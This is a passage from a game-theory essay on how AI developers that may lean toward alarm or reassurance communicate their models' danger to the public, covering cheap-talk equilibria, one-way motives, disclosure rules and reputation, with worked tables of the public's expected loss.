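The public hears the lowest statement for one model in nineteen, almost always from a reassurance-leaning developer. This statement adds little because it leads to nearly the same estimate as the second-lowest. The public's loss is 0.0197 with all four statements and 0.0199 in the equilibrium with three.

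Other odds give intermediate results. The figures below all use a lean of 0.1 and the most informative equilibrium.

| Probability of alarm (p) | Average lean (μ) | Most statements possible | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | No limit | 0.0087 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.0131 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.0197 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.0262 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 |

These losses agree with Li's finding that the listener does better when the odds are more balanced, but they also show that the benefit doesn't depend on perfect balance. The number of statements drops from unlimited to five when p reaches 0.6, but the loss rises steadily, roughly in proportion to the average lean. A public that is 75 per cent sure the developer leans towards alarm still gets about half the benefit of even odds.

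The number of statements can also mislead in the other direction, because an extra statement may add little information. If the public is 99 per cent sure that the developer leans towards alarm, a third statement is possible where certainty would allow only two. But the developer uses it for about 0.4 per cent of its models, and the loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0304. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) is a benchmark for the honesty of language models whose preferences differ from the listener's. It compares the number of messages a model uses with the most that a known lean permits, and treats substantially more as exceeding what an equilibrium allows. For a lean of 0.05 the limit is three. A speaker with an average lean of 0.05 and an unknown direction can sustain four, and one with an average lean of zero can sustain any number, so using many messages is evidence of unusual candour only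 if the listener knows the lean.

Unequal odds also change which developer misleads the public more. In the equilibrium with four statements, an alarm-leaning developer raises the public's average estimate from 0.50 to 0.53, while a reassurance-leaning one lowers it to 0.41. The public is right on average across the two kinds, so the reassurance-leaning kind, which is rarer, must distort the average three times as much. A public that mostly suspects an alarm-leaning developer is somewhat harder to alarm but easier to reassure.

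All these results assume that the developer knows its own lean. It may not, for example if it must describe its model before it can tell what rules its description will lead to. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) analyses an expert who does not know how far its interests will differ from the listener's, and proves that communication then follows Crawford and Sobel's model at the expected difference. The expert can act only on its average lean, so its statements are coarse but not ambiguous. At p = 0.75 such a developer could make three statements and would leave a loss of 0.0159, compared with 0.0197 for a developer that knows its lean. At even odds it would have no reason to distort, and the public could learn the exact truth.

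### When the developer may be honest

Now suppose the developer leans toward alarm by b with probability q and is otherwise honest, and the public does not know which is true. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied this kind of doubt about financial analysts, whose interests may or may not match those of investors. They found that any such doubt makes full revelation impossible.

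If every statement revealed the exact danger, an alarm-leaning developer with a model at 0.4 would use the words that mean 0.5. The public couldn't tell whether those words came from that developer or from an honest one with a model at 0.5, so it would settle on an estimate below 0.5. That estimate would be too low for the honest developer, which would have to exaggerate as well to be understood correctly. Even an honest developer is therefore drawn into the cycle of exaggeration and discounting, because it uses the same words as a developer that might be exaggerating.

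A set of broad categories stops the cycle. Morgan and Stocken found that rating systems of the kind brokerages use arise as equilibria, without anybody imposing them. Here the average lean is qb, so over most of the scale each gap between estimates must exceed the last by 4qb. If q is one half and b is 0.1, the gaps grow by 0.2, as they did in the example with p at 0.75. If the public is instead 99 per cent sure that the developer is honest, the gaps grow by only 0.004, and there is room for about twenty categories, the widest of which covers roughly a twelfth of the scale. Even slight doubt therefore makes exact reporting impossible, but most of the information still gets through.

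An honest developer can still be exact at the low end of the scale. Even with a harmless model, an alarm-leaning developer wants the public to estimate 0.1, so it would not make a statement that led to an estimate of 0.02. Only an honest developer would make that statement, so the public can take it as exact. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, explains that in Morgan and Stocken's equilibrium the honest adviser can convey exact news only with messages that it would never use if it were biased. This cannot work for any value above the sum of the lowest possible value and the suspected bias.

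With b at 0.1 and an even chance that the developer is honest, the exact zone runs from 0 to 0.093. Above it the developer has four categories, the lowest of which is negligibly narrow. The other three lead the public to estimates of 0.11, 0.32 and 0.74. An honest developer uses the highest category for every model above 0.53, so even if its model is close to the maximum danger of 1, it cannot raise the public's estimate above 0.74. It would have no loss if everyone knew it was honest. Suspicion alone creates a loss of 0.0128, most of it on models in the upper half of the scale.

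In Morgan and Stocken's setting, the suspected lean is toward good news about a company, so honest analysts can credibly convey bad news under certain conditions and can never credibly convey good news. For an AI developer, it depends on what the public suspects:

- If the public suspects only alarm, an honest developer can give precise reassurance about a nearly harmless model, but its severe warnings merge with those of developers that exaggerate.
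- If the public suspects only reassurance, the picture reverses. A developer that says its model is extremely dangerous is credible in detail, down to about 0.907 in the example, while its assurances of safety are vague.

Blanes i Vidal objects that the exact zone is very limited in most real cases and disappears if the scale has no end. For AI, this is a bigger problem for severe warnings than for reassurance. Reassurance relies on the scale having a lowest point, and "harmless" is a natural one. Severe warnings rely on a highest point, but it is harder to say what the most dangerous possible model would be. Without a highest point, the public could always wonder whether a frightening report came from a developer playing down something worse.

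Blanes i Vidal's own model uses a different definition of honesty. An honest analyst always reports what it believes, whether out of principle or fear of punishment, and does not adjust its words to the audience. A biased analyst exaggerates, giving a forecast that an honest analyst would give only with better news. The investor averages two readings of the forecast, one that takes it literally and one that corrects for the exaggeration. A more favourable forecast is more likely to come from a biased analyst, so the investor gives the literal reading less weight. The biased analyst then has to exaggerate more to get the same effect, and beyond some point a more favourable forecast does not move the investor any further.

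If a developer may lean toward alarm, this model implies that the public should discount its warnings on a sliding scale rather than sort them into categories. Mild reports move the public's estimate almost one for one, stronger warnings move it less and less, and the most extreme warnings move it no further. Morgan and Stocken's model gives the same result about which news is credible, but in their model reports fall into separate ratings. Which model fits better depends on whether an honest company simply publishes its assessment or chooses its words with the expected discount in mind. A company with a communications department probably does some of both.

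### When both suspicions are live

The exact zone at the bottom of the scale existed because only an honest developer would want the public's estimate to be very low. A reassurance-leaning developer also wants that, so if the public thinks that lean is possible, a claim that a model is nearly harmless may come from an honest developer or from one whose model is more dangerous by b. The public then has to raise its estimate, and an honest developer can no longer give precise reassurance. For the same reason, an honest developer can no longer give precise severe warnings once the public thinks an alarm lean is possible.

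But adding the second suspicion also brings the average lean closer to zero. Suppose the chance of honesty stays at one half, and the other half is split equally between the two leans of 0.1. The average lean is then zero, and there is no limit to the number of different statements a developer can use in the middle of the scale. An honest developer can correctly convey any danger level between about 0.11 and 0.89. It can lower the estimate only to 0.07 for a completely harmless model and raise it only to 0.93 for the most dangerous one.

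The honest developer's zone of exactness therefore moves from one end of the scale to the middle and becomes much longer. The public's loss falls from 0.0162, when it suspects only alarm, to 0.0045. Part of this improvement comes at the ends of the scale. The strongest warning is now 0.93, which is far more informative than the 0.74 an honest developer could reach when the public suspected only alarm. If the suspicions are not balanced, the gaps in the middle again grow by four times the remaining average lean.

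Morgan and Stocken's case also shows why secrecy about a lean is not always useful. If the public could learn whether the developer was honest or leaned toward alarm by 0.1, it would lose nothing with the honest developer and 0.0308 with the leaning one. The average loss would be 0.0154, slightly less than the 0.0162 it loses while in doubt. Li and Madarasz find that hiding a conflict of interest lets the more biased kind of expert communicate more precisely, and may do the same for the less biased kind if the two lean in different directions. Here the less biased kind is an honest developer, and hiding the conflict only makes that developer harder to understand.

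### Leans of unequal size

So far every lean has had the same size, but the rule for the gaps also holds when the sizes differ, because it uses only the average. The ambiguity of a middle statement is always the variance of the leans, however many there are.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example in which both possible leans point upward. The speaker's lean is 1/5 with probability 3/5 and 1/6 with probability 2/5. With two statements, the boundary is at 0.113 for a speaker with the larger lean and 0.147 for one with the smaller. The average of these boundaries, weighted by the odds of each lean, is 0.127, exactly where Crawford and Sobel's formula would put the boundary for the average lean. Their calculation leaves the odds of each lean unchanged after the listener hears a statement. A full solution would update those odds, which makes the match approximate. In the earlier example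 with p at 0.75, this correction moves the average boundary between two statements only from 0.400 to 0.403.

It is more realistic to let a developer's lean vary over a continuous range than to allow it only two values. Dimitrakas and Sarafidis studied uncertain motives in *Advice from an Expert with Unknown Motives* (2005). *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) credits them, along with Morgan and Stocken, with showing that revealing an expert's bias can hurt communication when the size of the bias is uncertain.

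Suppose a developer's lean toward alarm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Because danger cannot be negative, developers that want some low estimate x cannot have leans greater than x, and the average danger of their models is x/2. The disagreement between developer and public therefore approaches zero as x does. This allows infinitely many statements, crowded toward the bottom of the scale, where each boundary between statements is about 4.8 times as high as the one below it.

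Almost all of these statements are about models so close to harmless that the statements add no useful information. The public's loss is 0.0305, compared with 0.0308 when the lean is known to be 0.1, the average of the possible leans. If the public learned the exact size of the lean each time, its loss would average about 0.030. In this example, knowing how strongly the developer leans toward alarm makes almost no difference to the public's loss. Uncertainty about the direction had a far larger effect because it could bring the average lean to zero.

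Leans in opposite directions can also cancel when their odds are very unequal. Suppose that with probability 0.2 a developer gains greatly from alarm and wants the estimate 0.2 too high, and with probability 0.8 it gains a little from reassurance and wants the estimate 0.05 too low. The average lean is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0. The developer can again choose from an unlimited number of statements, and the public's loss is 0.0085, almost the same as with equal leans of 0.1 at even odds. If the public knew the lean each time, its loss would average 0.0249.

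The two cases have the same average and the same variance, but the same statement means something different in each. When the public estimates the danger at 0.5 from the developer's statement, the true danger is 0.55 with a probability of 80 per cent and 0.3 otherwise. The public usually underestimates the danger slightly and occasionally overestimates it by a lot. It cannot do better on average by correcting for the more likely motive. If the public reasoned that the developer was probably trying to reassure it and raised the estimate to 0.55, it would be exactly right four times in five, but its average squared error would rise from 0.01 to 0.0125.

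Going by the more likely motive alone can lead the public to correct in the wrong direction. If the rare developer that gains from alarm wanted an estimate 0.3 too high, and the odds were unchanged, the average lean would be 0.02 toward alarm. In the middle of the scale, the public should then discount what it hears as slightly alarmist, even though four developers in five are trying to reassure it.

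## Developers that want the same public response whatever the danger

The results so far assume that a developer wants the public's estimate of the danger to be higher when its model is more dangerous, and that it wants to shift that estimate only a limited distance from the truth. Some firms may instead be one-way developers, which want the estimate as high as possible, or as low as possible, whatever the true danger. A company that raises money on the power of its technology might gain from every increase in public fear, and a company that depends on quick releases might gain from every decrease.

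### One-way developers on their own

Suppose every developer is a one-way alarmist and the public knows it. If one statement led to an estimate of 0.6 and another to 0.4, every developer would choose the first, even for a harmless model. The public would then learn nothing from it and return to its estimate of 1/2. So all the statements in use must lead to the same estimate, and the public's loss stays at 0.0833. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves the same result for messages between two sides that may fall into conflict, because every kind of sender wants the other side to cooperate more. Talk becomes partly informative there only if sending a message lowers some senders' payoffs slightly more than others', and then it is no longer cheap talk.

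The estimate is still 1/2 when the two motives are mixed. If half the developers are one-way alarmists and half want the lowest possible estimate, their statements can at most show which motive each developer has, and that motive is unrelated to the danger.

A developer that wants the same public response whatever the danger can still say something credible if the public has several kinds of response available. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that a speaker whose preferences do not depend on the facts gains credibility by making its self-serving claims less informative. In an AI version of their leading example, a model poses one of two equally likely dangers: it could help people build weapons, or it could escape its operators' control. A regulator can pass weapons rules, control rules or neither, and passes rules only if it is at least 75 per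 cent sure which danger the model poses. The developer always prefers rules to no rules and values control rules twice as much as weapons rules.

If the regulator fully believed the developer, the developer would always warn about loss of control, so that warning can be only partly reliable. The developer gives it whenever loss of control is the real danger, and also in a third of the cases where the real danger is weapons. The regulator is then exactly 75 per cent sure that the danger is loss of control, and has no preference between passing control rules and doing nothing. If it passes them half the time, the developer expects the same benefit from either warning and has no reason to change how it warns.

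This balance fails if the developer values control rules even slightly more than twice as much, because it would then always warn about loss of control. In *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2024) report a 2021 proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that, in one class of these games, no informative equilibrium survives even slight doubt about the speaker's preferences. Steg and colleagues study a milder change, in which the listener still knows the speaker's preferences but those preferences depend slightly on the facts. With two possible states of the world, the best result for the speaker survives this change. Doubt about the speaker's preferences is therefore more damaging than a slight dependence on the facts, which is the opposite of what happened with moderate leans.

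With a single danger scale and squared losses, one-way developers cannot usefully inform the public even in this indirect way. They could credibly distinguish "very safe or very dangerous" from "somewhere in between", because the public's estimate would be 1/2 in both cases. But since the estimate stays the same, the distinction is no use to the public.

### How honest developers make some reports credible

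Now suppose a share h of developers report the true danger θ as a number, and the remaining share q are one-way alarmists. The public knows the shares but cannot tell which kind of developer it is hearing from.

If the public believed every report, all the alarmists would report 1. Almost every report of 1 would then come from an alarmist, so the public's estimate after seeing one would be near 1/2. A report of 0.9 would lead to a higher estimate, because only honest developers would be using it, so alarmists would switch to 0.9 and make that report less credible too. They stop switching only when every report they use leads to the same estimate, c, and no other report leads to a higher one.

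This c is the highest level of danger that a report can make the public believe. Reports below c come only from honest developers, so the public believes them exactly. After any report above c, the public believes the danger is only c.

To find the cap, take a report m that lies above it. Honest developers make this report with density h, and their models have danger m. Alarmists make it with some density g(m), and their models have an average danger of 1/2, because their choice of report has nothing to do with the model. The public's estimate is the weighted average of the two, which must equal c:

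[h × m + g(m) × 1/2] / [h + g(m)] = c, which gives g(m) = h(m − c)/(c − 1/2).

The density of alarmists therefore rises in a straight line from zero at the cap to its highest value at a report of 1. Alarmists crowd toward the most extreme reports because those reports, when honest, describe the most dangerous models, and it takes more alarmists to drag the average down to c. Adding up g(m) from c to 1 must account for all the alarmists:

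h(1 − c)²/2 = q(c − 1/2).

If half the developers are honest, c is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Alarmists send 71 per cent of reports of 0.8 and 83 per cent of reports of 1. An honest developer whose model is as dangerous as possible can raise the public's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.586.

The public makes no error about honest developers whose models' danger is below the cap. Its average squared error is (1 − c)³/3, or 0.0237, across all honest developers and 1/12 + (c − 1/2)², or 0.0907, across alarmists. The error for alarmists is slightly larger than if the public had ignored them. If half the developers are honest and half are alarmists, the overall average is 0.0572. It would fall to 0.0417 if the public could recognise the honest developers.

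The cap is high only if nearly all developers are honest. For warnings to raise the estimate to 0.6, 56 per cent of developers must be honest. The share rises to eight in nine for an estimate of 0.75, and to 80 in 81 for 0.9. If a regulator would halt a release only at an estimate of 0.75, and one developer in five is a one-way alarmist, no warning can lead to a halt, however many honest developers give it.

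*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) finds a similar cap when a speaker commissions a report and may get the chance to replace its result. A speaker that controls the report sends the message that benefits it most, so no other message can benefit it more. In the paper's example, a government wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the firm makes a large investment only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the economy is good. If the central bank that writes the report has a two-thirds chance of resisting the government, an accurate official report is just persuasive enough. If the chance is any lower, no report can bring about the large investment, and average investment drops abruptly from 4/3 to 1.

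In the same example, the firm does better with this imperfect bank than with one that always resists the government. If the bank always resists, the government commissions a report that is wrong a quarter of the time, since that is enough to persuade the firm. With the weaker bank, the government has to commission an accurate report. In the game above, doubt cannot lead honest developers to reveal more, because they already report everything they know.

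That game also assumes that honest developers tell the truth automatically. *Honesty vs. advocacy* (Kim and Pogach, 2014) compares speakers of this kind with unbiased speakers who choose their words strategically. In that game, both kinds would report truthfully. Below the cap, telling the truth gets a strategic honest developer the estimate it wants. Above the cap, it can't do better than c, which the truth already gets it. But strategic developers could also end up in a babbling equilibrium, where the public ignores every report. If honest developers always tell the truth, the public would be wrong to ignore everyone, because alarmists have no reason to imitate low reports.

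### When the public suspects both motives

Low reports were credible because no alarmist would make them. *Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) uses the same logic in a model where the speaker may know nothing and just prefer higher or lower actions. Uninformed speakers never send certain messages, so they add no noise to them.

Now suppose half the developers are still honest, a quarter are one-way alarmists, and a quarter are one-way developers that want the lowest possible estimate. With q at one quarter, the equation for the cap gives c = (3 − √3)/2, or 0.634. By symmetry there is also a floor at 0.366, and the public's estimate after any report below the floor is 0.366. The public now believes only reports between 0.366 and 0.634, and its loss rises from 0.0572 to 0.0670.

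The reversal does not depend on half the developers being honest:

| Share of honest developers | Believed reports, only alarm suspected | Public's loss | Believed reports, both motives equally suspected | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 to 0.760 | 0.0192 | 0.187 to 0.813 | 0.0221 |
| 75% | 0 to 0.667 | 0.0370 | 0.274 to 0.726 | 0.0439 |
| 50% | 0 to 0.586 | 0.0572 | 0.366 to 0.634 | 0.0670 |
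| 10% | 0 to 0.513 | 0.0790 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.0827 |

Splitting the motives makes alarm slightly more credible. When half the developers are honest, the cap on the public's estimate rises from 0.586 to 0.634, because only half as many alarmists send high reports. But the public loses much more at the bottom of the scale, where it used to believe every report. It now takes the reports of only 27 per cent of honest developers at face value, down from 59 per cent. One-way developers also mislead it more, because each can now move its estimate 0.134 away from 1/2 instead of 0.086.

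With moderate leans, uncertainty about the direction helped because every statement still depended on the true danger and the opposite errors cancelled. A one-way developer's statement doesn't depend on the danger, so there is no error to cancel. The public learns only from honest developers, and it can identify them only when they make reports that the other developers avoid. Alarmists avoid low reports and developers that want to reassure avoid high ones, so when both are present, there are no reports that both avoid, except because of the cap and the floor.

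Even a small chance that a developer wants to reassure the public can raise the public's loss considerably. If 50% of developers are honest, 45% are alarmists and 5% want to reassure, the public believes only reports from 0.23 to 0.59, and its loss is 0.0625. This increase in loss is more than half of what an even split between alarmists and reassurers would cause.

The reversal can also occur when a developer's ambitions are limited. If an alarm-leaning developer's lean is at least as large as the cap, it wants an estimate at or above the cap even for a harmless model, so it behaves like a one-way alarmist. In the examples with half the developers honest, a lean of 0.634 is enough. At a lean of 0.1, the second suspicion helped the public, so not knowing the direction starts to harm the public somewhere between those two values. Applying the theory to a real company therefore requires at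 least a rough idea of how far the company would like to push the public, as well as which way.

### Leans toward both extremes

A developer's lean may also change with the danger of its model. For example, it may want to reassure the public about a fairly safe model and alarm them about a fairly dangerous one. Even if the public understands this pattern, they won't know which way the developer leans today, because they don't know how dangerous its model is.

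Several business motives could produce this pattern. A company might want its ordinary products to pass as harmless, so that customers adopt them readily, but want strict licensing for its most powerful models, because few rivals could build such models under those rules. The pattern may also arise because the public bears the burden of its own response and the developer does not. *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe* (Deimen and Szalay, 2024) studies a similar case, in which the listener bears the burden of adapting to the facts. The speaker therefore wants a larger adjustment than the listener does, and the disagreement grows with the size of the adjustment.

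Take a lean of 0.2 × (θ − 1/2). It runs from −0.1 for a harmless model to +0.1 for the most dangerous one, and is zero in the middle. This is an outward bias in Gordon's sense, so equilibria exist with every number of statements. A developer at a boundary must again be indifferent between the two neighbouring estimates. If s is the distance of a boundary from 1/2, counted as negative below the middle, this condition becomes

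next s = 2.8 × current s − previous s.

With unlimited statements, each boundary moving outward from 1/2 is about 2.38 times as far from 1/2 as the one before it. The outermost three above 1/2 are at 0.537, 0.588 and 0.710, and the boundaries below 1/2 mirror those above. The public's loss is 0.0208 with two statements, 0.0099 with three, 0.0065 with four and 0.0044 with an unlimited number.

Nearly all the extra statements describe AI models close to the middle, where the developer and the public agree. The strongest warning still covers everything from 0.71 to 1, so the public cannot tell a serious danger from an extreme one. This matters more if extreme dangers are more likely than the uniform scale implies. In an earlier version of their paper, Szalay and Deimen found that when extreme states are more likely, the speaker can communicate less, and the listener can do better by handing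 over the decision. Handing the decision to an AI developer would mean letting it set its own rules, which the public might reject for reasons outside the theoretical model.

*Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* shows how a third party can move the point of agreement. Households tell an electricity operator how much they need power, and the operator decides how much each one gets. A household ignores the costs it causes across the grid but pays the tariff, so the tariff sets the level of need at which the household and the operator want it to have the same amount of power. The tariff that minimises the average squared disagreement puts this level at each household's average need, and the number of possible messages is then unlimited. In simulations, a tariff only 1 per cent higher reduced the number of messages to nine, five and four for the three groups of households.

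The welfare gain depended much less on the number of messages. At the best tariff, two messages per household achieved 71 per cent of the benefit of full information, and twelve achieved 99 per cent.

A government could in principle do something similar with a levy or subsidy that shifted an AI developer's lean by the same amount at every danger level. In the example above, a shift of up to 0.1 in either direction would keep the point of agreement on the scale. A larger shift would move it off the scale and again limit the number of statements. But to choose the right shift, the government would need to know the developer's interests in some detail.

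### Leans toward the middle

The opposite pattern is at least as easy to imagine. A company with a weak model might exaggerate its danger to impress investors, while a company with a very dangerous model might play it down to avoid a ban or lawsuits. A company that wanted the same moderate regulation whatever it built would behave the same way. Gordon calls this an inward bias, because when the danger is very low or very high, the speaker wants a less extreme decision than the listener does.

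With a lean of −0.2 × (θ − 1/2), the 2.8 in the boundary rule becomes 1.2, and at most four statements are possible. The four-statement equilibrium has boundaries at 0.083, 0.5 and 0.917, so its first and last statements are precise but rare. The three-statement equilibrium has boundaries at 0.273 and 0.727. The public's loss is lower with three statements (0.0112) than with four (0.0122), because the public can recognise a moderately dangerous model as moderate instead of placing it in one of two wide ranges on either side of 1/2.

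Gordon's stability test also selects the equilibrium with three statements. He proved that when an inward bias is symmetric around the middle, the only stable equilibrium has one statement fewer than the maximum. Here that equilibrium is also the best one for the public.

With unlimited statements, the public loses more on average when a developer leans toward the middle (0.0112) than when it leans equally far toward the extremes (0.0044). Almost all of the difference comes from models of moderate danger. The strongest warning covers models with danger above 0.73 if the developer leans toward the middle and above 0.71 if it leans toward the extremes, so a regulator concerned only with the most dangerous models would learn about as much from either developer.

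## Learning a developer's lean from declarations and from its record

So far the public has had to rely on what it already knew about the developer's lean, but it could try to find out more. A government could force AI companies to disclose what they stand to gain from alarm or reassurance, or a company could declare its lean voluntarily. If neither happens, the public could study the company's past statements.

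### Compulsory disclosure

Li and Madarasz compare a rule that makes an expert disclose its bias with a case where the listener learns about the bias only through the expert's advice. They find that both sides are often better off without disclosure. If the public doesn't know a developer's lean, it corrects only for the average lean it expects. A developer with an unusually large lean therefore faces a milder correction than it would if the public knew its lean, and can speak more precisely.

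Whether a developer with a smaller lean also gains depends on which way it leans. Suppose half of all developers lean toward alarm by 0.3, so much that nothing they say is credible if the public knows about the lean. The other half lean by 0.1, either toward reassurance or toward alarm. The table shows losses under disclosure before the arrow and losses under silence with two statements after it.

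| Lean of the milder developer | Public's loss | Loss of the developer with a lean of 0.3 | Loss of the milder developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 toward reassurance | 0.0571 → 0.0462 | 0.1733 → 0.1034 | 0.0408 → 0.0234 |
| 0.1 toward alarm | 0.0571 → 0.0594 | 0.1733 → 0.1403 | 0.0408 → 0.0603 |

If the milder developer leans toward reassurance, everybody is better off when leans are not disclosed. The average lean is 0.1 toward alarm, so the public marks statements down, as a reassurance-leaning developer wants. With disclosure, the public would mark that developer's statements up. If both developers lean toward alarm, the average lean is 0.2, and without disclosure the public suspects the milder one of twice its actual lean. This raises the milder developer's loss by almost half and leaves the public slightly worse off too.

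Disclosure can also make a developer's statements useless. Suppose the lean is 0.3 and equally likely to be in either direction. If the public learns the direction, it can believe nothing the developer says, and its loss is 0.0833. If the direction is not disclosed, two statements lead to estimates of 0.34 and 0.66, and the loss is 0.0577. The public can also infer something about the direction from what the developer says, since after "low danger" it can be 80 per cent sure that the developer leans toward reassurance. Li and Madarasz identify such cases, in which the advice itself can reveal the lean but a duty to disclose it would make the advice worthless.

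Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, note that the result depends on cheap talk, a bias that is not too large, and the basic game's assumptions of a uniform scale, squared losses and a fully informed expert. If the expert can instead withhold evidence but not falsify it, they find that disclosing the bias helps the listener when the expert is always informed.

### The case for disclosure

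One-way developers give the public a much better reason to want disclosure. In the earlier example where half of developers are honest and the public suspects both one-way motives equally, disclosure that identified the honest developers would cut the public's loss from 0.0670 to 0.0417. The public would also fully believe those developers' most severe warnings. Keeping developers' leans hidden would preserve no useful information in this case, because one-way developers convey nothing about the danger anyway.

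The theory also assumes that the public interprets every statement correctly. A credulous public that believed a one-way alarmist would rate every model's danger at 1, which gives a loss of 0.333. Even if disclosure only persuaded the public to ignore the alarmist, it would cut that loss to 0.0833. Credulity does far less harm when the lean is moderate, because the error is then never larger than the lean. Li and Liu note that experiments on how real advisers and listeners respond to disclosure have reached different conclusions.

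Disclosure may change the lean as well as reveal it. Sah and Loewenstein (2013), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that both mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. Doctors, for example, can refuse gifts from drug companies' sales representatives. An AI company that had to publish its staff's bonuses for an early launch might stop paying them. But if the public thinks a lean of 0.1 is equally likely to go either way, disclosure would have to cut that lean to about 0.026 or less to match the best result possible without disclosure.

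### A lone developer's declaration

Even with no duty to disclose, a developer could state its lean before it tests its model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether an expert would do so truthfully. In their game, the expert announces its bias, learns the facts, and then gives advice. The announcement is cheap talk, as is the advice. The experts differ more in the size of their bias than in its direction, but the same algebra applies to both.

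Suppose a developer leans toward alarm by 0.1. If it says so and the public believes it, its two statements lead to estimates of 0.15 and 0.65. If it instead claims to lean toward reassurance by the same amount and is believed, the estimates are 0.35 and 0.85. It can then say "high danger" for every model above 0.5, and within each range the public's estimate will match, on average, what the developer wants the public to believe. Its loss falls from 0.0408 to 0.0208. A reassurance-leaning developer gains exactly as much by claiming to lean toward alarm. Since both would lie, the public would have no reason to believe either.

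The public might try to pay for candour, by giving a developer that admits to a large lean the benefit of a finer vocabulary afterwards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this fails. Let n and m be the numbers of statements available after the two possible declarations, and let the two leans be β₁ and β₂. If each kind of developer made the other's declaration, their combined gain would be

(β₁ − β₂)² × (2 − 1/n − 1/m).

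This is positive unless both declarations lead to useless talk, so at least one kind of developer always gains by lying. If the vocabulary offered for declaring the larger lean is fine enough to make the developer with that lean declare it truthfully, the developer with the smaller lean also has a reason to declare the larger one. Rewarding declarations by lottery does not help either.

### Two developers competing to be heard

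Competition can make truthful declarations possible. In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, two experts each have a lean of either 1/6 or 1/5. They declare their leans simultaneously, and the listener then chooses one expert to advise it. We can think of the experts as two AI companies and the listener as a regulator. If the declarations match, the regulator chooses a company by coin toss and listens to its advice. If they differ, it chooses the company that declared the smaller lean but ignores its advice. The rejected company does no better than if the regulator had consulted it and ignored its advice.

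The talk that follows is therefore useful only when the declarations match, so each company has a reason to declare what its rival will probably declare. If the larger lean is common, a company that has it does best to admit it. A company with the smaller lean gains little by claiming the larger one, because a match would give it only an even chance of being selected. Both kinds of company tell the truth when the probability of the larger lean is between about 61 and 81 per cent.

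This honesty leaves the regulator worse off. If the larger lean has a probability of 70 per cent, the declarations differ 42 per cent of the time, and when they do, the regulator learns nothing about the danger. Its loss is 0.069, compared with about 0.057 if nobody had declared anything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct an example in which the listener benefits, but the listener must commit to choosing the more biased expert 65 per cent of the time when the declarations differ, and that expert must suffer an extra penalty if rejected. A regulator seems unlikely to make such a commitment publicly.

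### Building credibility and spending it

A record is harder to fake than a declaration because the developer has to give something up to build it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by being accurate repeatedly. Because credibility makes later statements more persuasive, even an adviser with hostile interests has a reason to be accurate for a while and then, at some point, to use the listener's trust to deceive.

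Bénabou and Laroque extended this model in 1992 to advisers whose own information is imperfect. A false statement may then be an honest mistake, so one lie does not expose a dishonest adviser. Such an adviser can alternate between building its reputation and exploiting it. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) finds that it does the most to build its reputation when that reputation is middling. When its reputation is very good or very bad, one more report changes that reputation little, so the adviser lies most of the time.

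A developer's good record is therefore weak evidence that its next statement is honest when the stakes are much higher than before. Suppose an AI company has reported accurately on ten minor models and now has to describe the model its next funding round depends on. An honest company could have the same record up to that point as a dishonest one that was waiting to lie until it had more to gain.

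### Honest warnings that damage a reputation

Sobel, and Bénabou and Laroque, assumed that a good adviser always tells the truth. Morris asked whether it would, and the answer depends on what the bad adviser wants. In the earlier models, the bad adviser wants the listener to be wrong, so accuracy is a sign of good faith and an honest adviser has no reason to fear telling the truth. Morris's bad adviser wants the same thing whatever the facts, as a one-way alarmist does, so warnings count against an adviser even if they prove correct.

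Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the developer's tests give the right answer three times in four. Half of developers are honest. The other half are one-way alarmists that care equally about this model and the next, and so always warn. The public learns whether the model was dangerous before the developer speaks again. If an honest developer warns correctly, the public's belief in its honesty falls from 50 to 43 per cent, because an alarmist was certain to give the same warning. A false alarm lowers that belief from 50 to 20 per cent. Reassurance, even if wrong, raises it to 100 per cent.

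An honest developer whose tests point to danger now has a reason to suppress the warning, because it wants the public to estimate the danger correctly next time as well as this time. Suppression would lead the public to an estimate of 0.25 instead of 0.58 and add 0.222 to the expected loss on this model, while the improved reputation would reduce the expected loss on the next one by 0.019. So the developer warns unless the next decision matters about twelve times as much as this one. If honest advisers avoid warning, a warning marks its author as an alarmist, so alarmists stop warning too. Morris proves that when the next decision matters enough, the current statement conveys no information.

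Twelve to one is a high threshold, but a company may expect to advise on many later models, and each may be more dangerous than the last. Morris finds that a longer relationship has mixed effects, because an honest adviser also has more time to earn trust by telling the truth.

### Fear of both labels

A developer may worry about being called complacent as well as alarmist. Morris notes that an honest adviser can always tell the truth if there are only two possible reports and bad advisers are equally likely to lean either way. Each report makes the adviser look like one kind of bad adviser, so neither is safer. With more than two levels of danger, Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle.

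Suppose a developer speaks about one model today and another next year. Each model's danger is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. The developer knows which, but the public does not learn how dangerous today's model is before next year. Half of developers are honest, a quarter are one-way alarmists, and a quarter always want the lowest estimate. The one-way developers care only about today's result. If honest developers tell the truth, the public responds as follows.

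| Today's statement | Who makes it | Public's estimate | Chance that the developer is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | Honest developers with a model at 1; all alarmists | 0.7 | 40% |
| "Medium" | Honest developers with a model at 1/2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| "Low" | Honest developers with a model at 0; all complacent developers | 0.3 | 40% |

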